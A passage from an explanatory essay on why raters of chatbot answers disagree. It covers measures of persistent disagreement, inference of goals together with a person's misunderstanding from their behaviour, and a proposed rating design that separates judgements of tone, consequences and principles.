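Xu and Jurgens cite a study in which annotators were inconsistent about 25% of the time across four language tasks. If chatbot raters contradicted themselves that often and disagreed with each other 40% of the time, τ would be 2 × (0.40 − 0.25), or 0.3, and much of the apparent conflict between raters would come from their own inconsistency.

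Developers can distinguish random preferences from hidden ties if they let raters abstain, but not from repeats alone. The share of raters who abstain is α, and the share who choose A minus the share who choose B is still μ. Developers need both repeats and abstentions to learn all three quantities.

These results assume that only a rater's lasting views connect her first and second judgements. A rater who remembers her earlier answer and repeats it will make τ look too high. Raters may also abstain to save effort.

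Saravanan and colleagues tested the theory only on simulated ratings. In the simulations, 512 single votes per pair, with at most 64 repeats and 64 ratings that allowed abstention, were enough to classify disagreements reliably. Their mathematical guarantee would require far more data, about 3,800 repeats and 15,300 single votes for 95% confidence on a single pair whose values lie at least 0.2 from the cut-offs. MultiPref has four raters per pair, so developers would have to combine many pairs.

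The paper also proposes that developers ask for more information if many raters have no preference. Otherwise, they should personalise the chatbot when τ is high and treat the disagreement as noise when τ is low. This rule does not suit a level mismatch. The tone rater and the honesty rater each repeat their own choice, so τ is high and developers following the rule would give them different chatbots, even though the two might agree if asked a clearer question. Saravanan and colleagues acknowledge that persistent disagreement may come from lasting differences in values, but also from "different evaluation rubrics or hidden task interpretations".

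### Inferring what a person noticed

The closest explicit model of this ambiguity comes from research on inferring goals from behaviour. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Alice, who wants coffee and would much rather go to a bakery than a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through a building. She doesn't know the building is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knew would conclude that she prefers fast food.

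The usual method infers only a person's goals. Rane and colleagues also infer the simplified picture of the situation that the person was using:

P(goals, picture | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | goals, picture) × P(goals, picture)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The formula gives higher probability to combinations of goals and picture that were plausible to begin with and would make the observed behaviour likely.

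They tested this in mazes where some blocks had notches that worked as shortcuts. In the hardest case, a simulated person preferred a pink goal to a yellow one but treated every block as solid, so she could reach the pink goal in only one of three mazes. A model that inferred only goals confidently inferred that she preferred yellow. The joint model correctly inferred that she preferred pink and that she did not understand the notches.

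The researchers then showed the same routes to 100 people. At least 98% inferred the right goal in every case except the hardest, where 70% did. Across scenarios, people's inferences about goals correlated at 0.970 with the joint model's and at 0.757 with those of the model that ignored the person's picture. These figures are rough because there were only four scenarios. The researchers also programmed in the possible misunderstanding, and they accept that this wouldn't work in real situations, where far too many misunderstandings are possible.

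The paper does not discuss ratings, but a level of judgement resembles a simplified picture. The tone rater may choose the polished answer because honesty matters little to her, or because she never noticed that the answer was evasive. The joint model could solve the hardest case because in one maze the simulated person could reach the pink goal without using a notch. Separating the two explanations for a rater's choice would take a similar test, such as a pair in which one answer is obviously evasive. If the tone rater picks the honest answer there, she probably cares about honesty but doesn't usually look for it.

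### A design that could separate levels from values

A more direct approach is to have the same people judge the same pairs, first freely and then by answering a separate question for each level. No study seems to have done this with chatbot answers, so the design below is an untested inference from the research.

The nearest precedent is *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (Anand, Sankar and colleagues, 2026), a study of computer-generated speech that collected over 120,000 comparisons from more than 1,900 people in 10 Indian languages. Raters heard two recordings and made an overall choice. To stop them from rationalising that choice afterwards, the system locked it before asking them to compare the recordings on six qualities, including intelligibility, expressiveness and background noise. Given these six judgements, a model trained on some of the languages predicted overall choices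 in the others with 86.1% accuracy. However, the team pooled all the raters in this analysis, and all six qualities concern how the speech sounds.

A version for chatbot answers could have four steps:

1. Raters compare each pair freely, with an option to say they have no preference, and the system locks their choices.
2. Some days later, they repeat a sample of these comparisons, so that researchers can estimate persistent disagreement.
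3. They judge the same pairs under three questions: which answer reads better, which would leave the people affected better off if the user relied on it, and which is better judged only by the principles an adviser should follow. They repeat a sample of these too.
4. They see all their answers for a pair together and may change their overall choice.

The question about principles should not name a specific principle. Raters who put honesty first and raters who put the user's autonomy first may agree on which answer is more honest, so a question about honesty would hide their disagreement over which principle matters more.

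| Persistent disagreement in the free comparisons, and… | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Agreement on all three questions, and raters move towards agreement in step 4 | Level mismatch |
| Agreement on all three questions, but raters keep their choices in step 4 | They weigh the levels differently, which is a difference in values |
| Disagreement about principles | Different values |
| Disagreement about who would be better off | Different factual beliefs, or different ideas of what is good for people |
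| Disagreement about which reads better | Different tastes |

The friend question alone would not distinguish the tone and harm raters, who both chose the polished answer. To tell them apart, the researchers would need pairs in which one answer reads better and the other has better consequences. Suppose raters choose the answer their own level favors 80% of the time, and one rater picks the better-written answer in three such pairs. Each choice is four times as likely if she judges the surface as if she judges consequences. If both levels were equally likely at the start, the odds are now 64 to 1 that she judges the surface.

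Locking the first choice does not stop it from influencing later answers. A rater who likes the polished answer may decide that it is also the more principled one, which would make a level mismatch look like a conflict over values. Comparing raters who make the first choice with raters who answer only the three questions would show how common this is.

High predictive accuracy would not show which level a rater used either. In *SpeechCritic* (2026), another study of speech, an equally weighted sum of human votes on five qualities predicted 93.0% of overall preferences in one set of comparisons and 82.6% in another where raters agreed less. The researchers caution that this does not show that the five qualities caused those preferences.

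Researchers could also ask raters which features mattered to their choice. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* combines these answers with ordinary comparisons. For example, if someone says she prefers a mushroom because of its colour and shape, she probably does not care about its weight. Similarly, a rater who says she chose an answer for its tone may not have considered its consequences.

In step 4, some raters may change their choices only because they think the researchers want them to be consistent. To check for this, a control group could see its earlier free choices again and have the same chance to revise them, but without the three questions. If that group changed its choices just as often and in the same direction, the revisions in step 4 would not be evidence that raters had overlooked a level.
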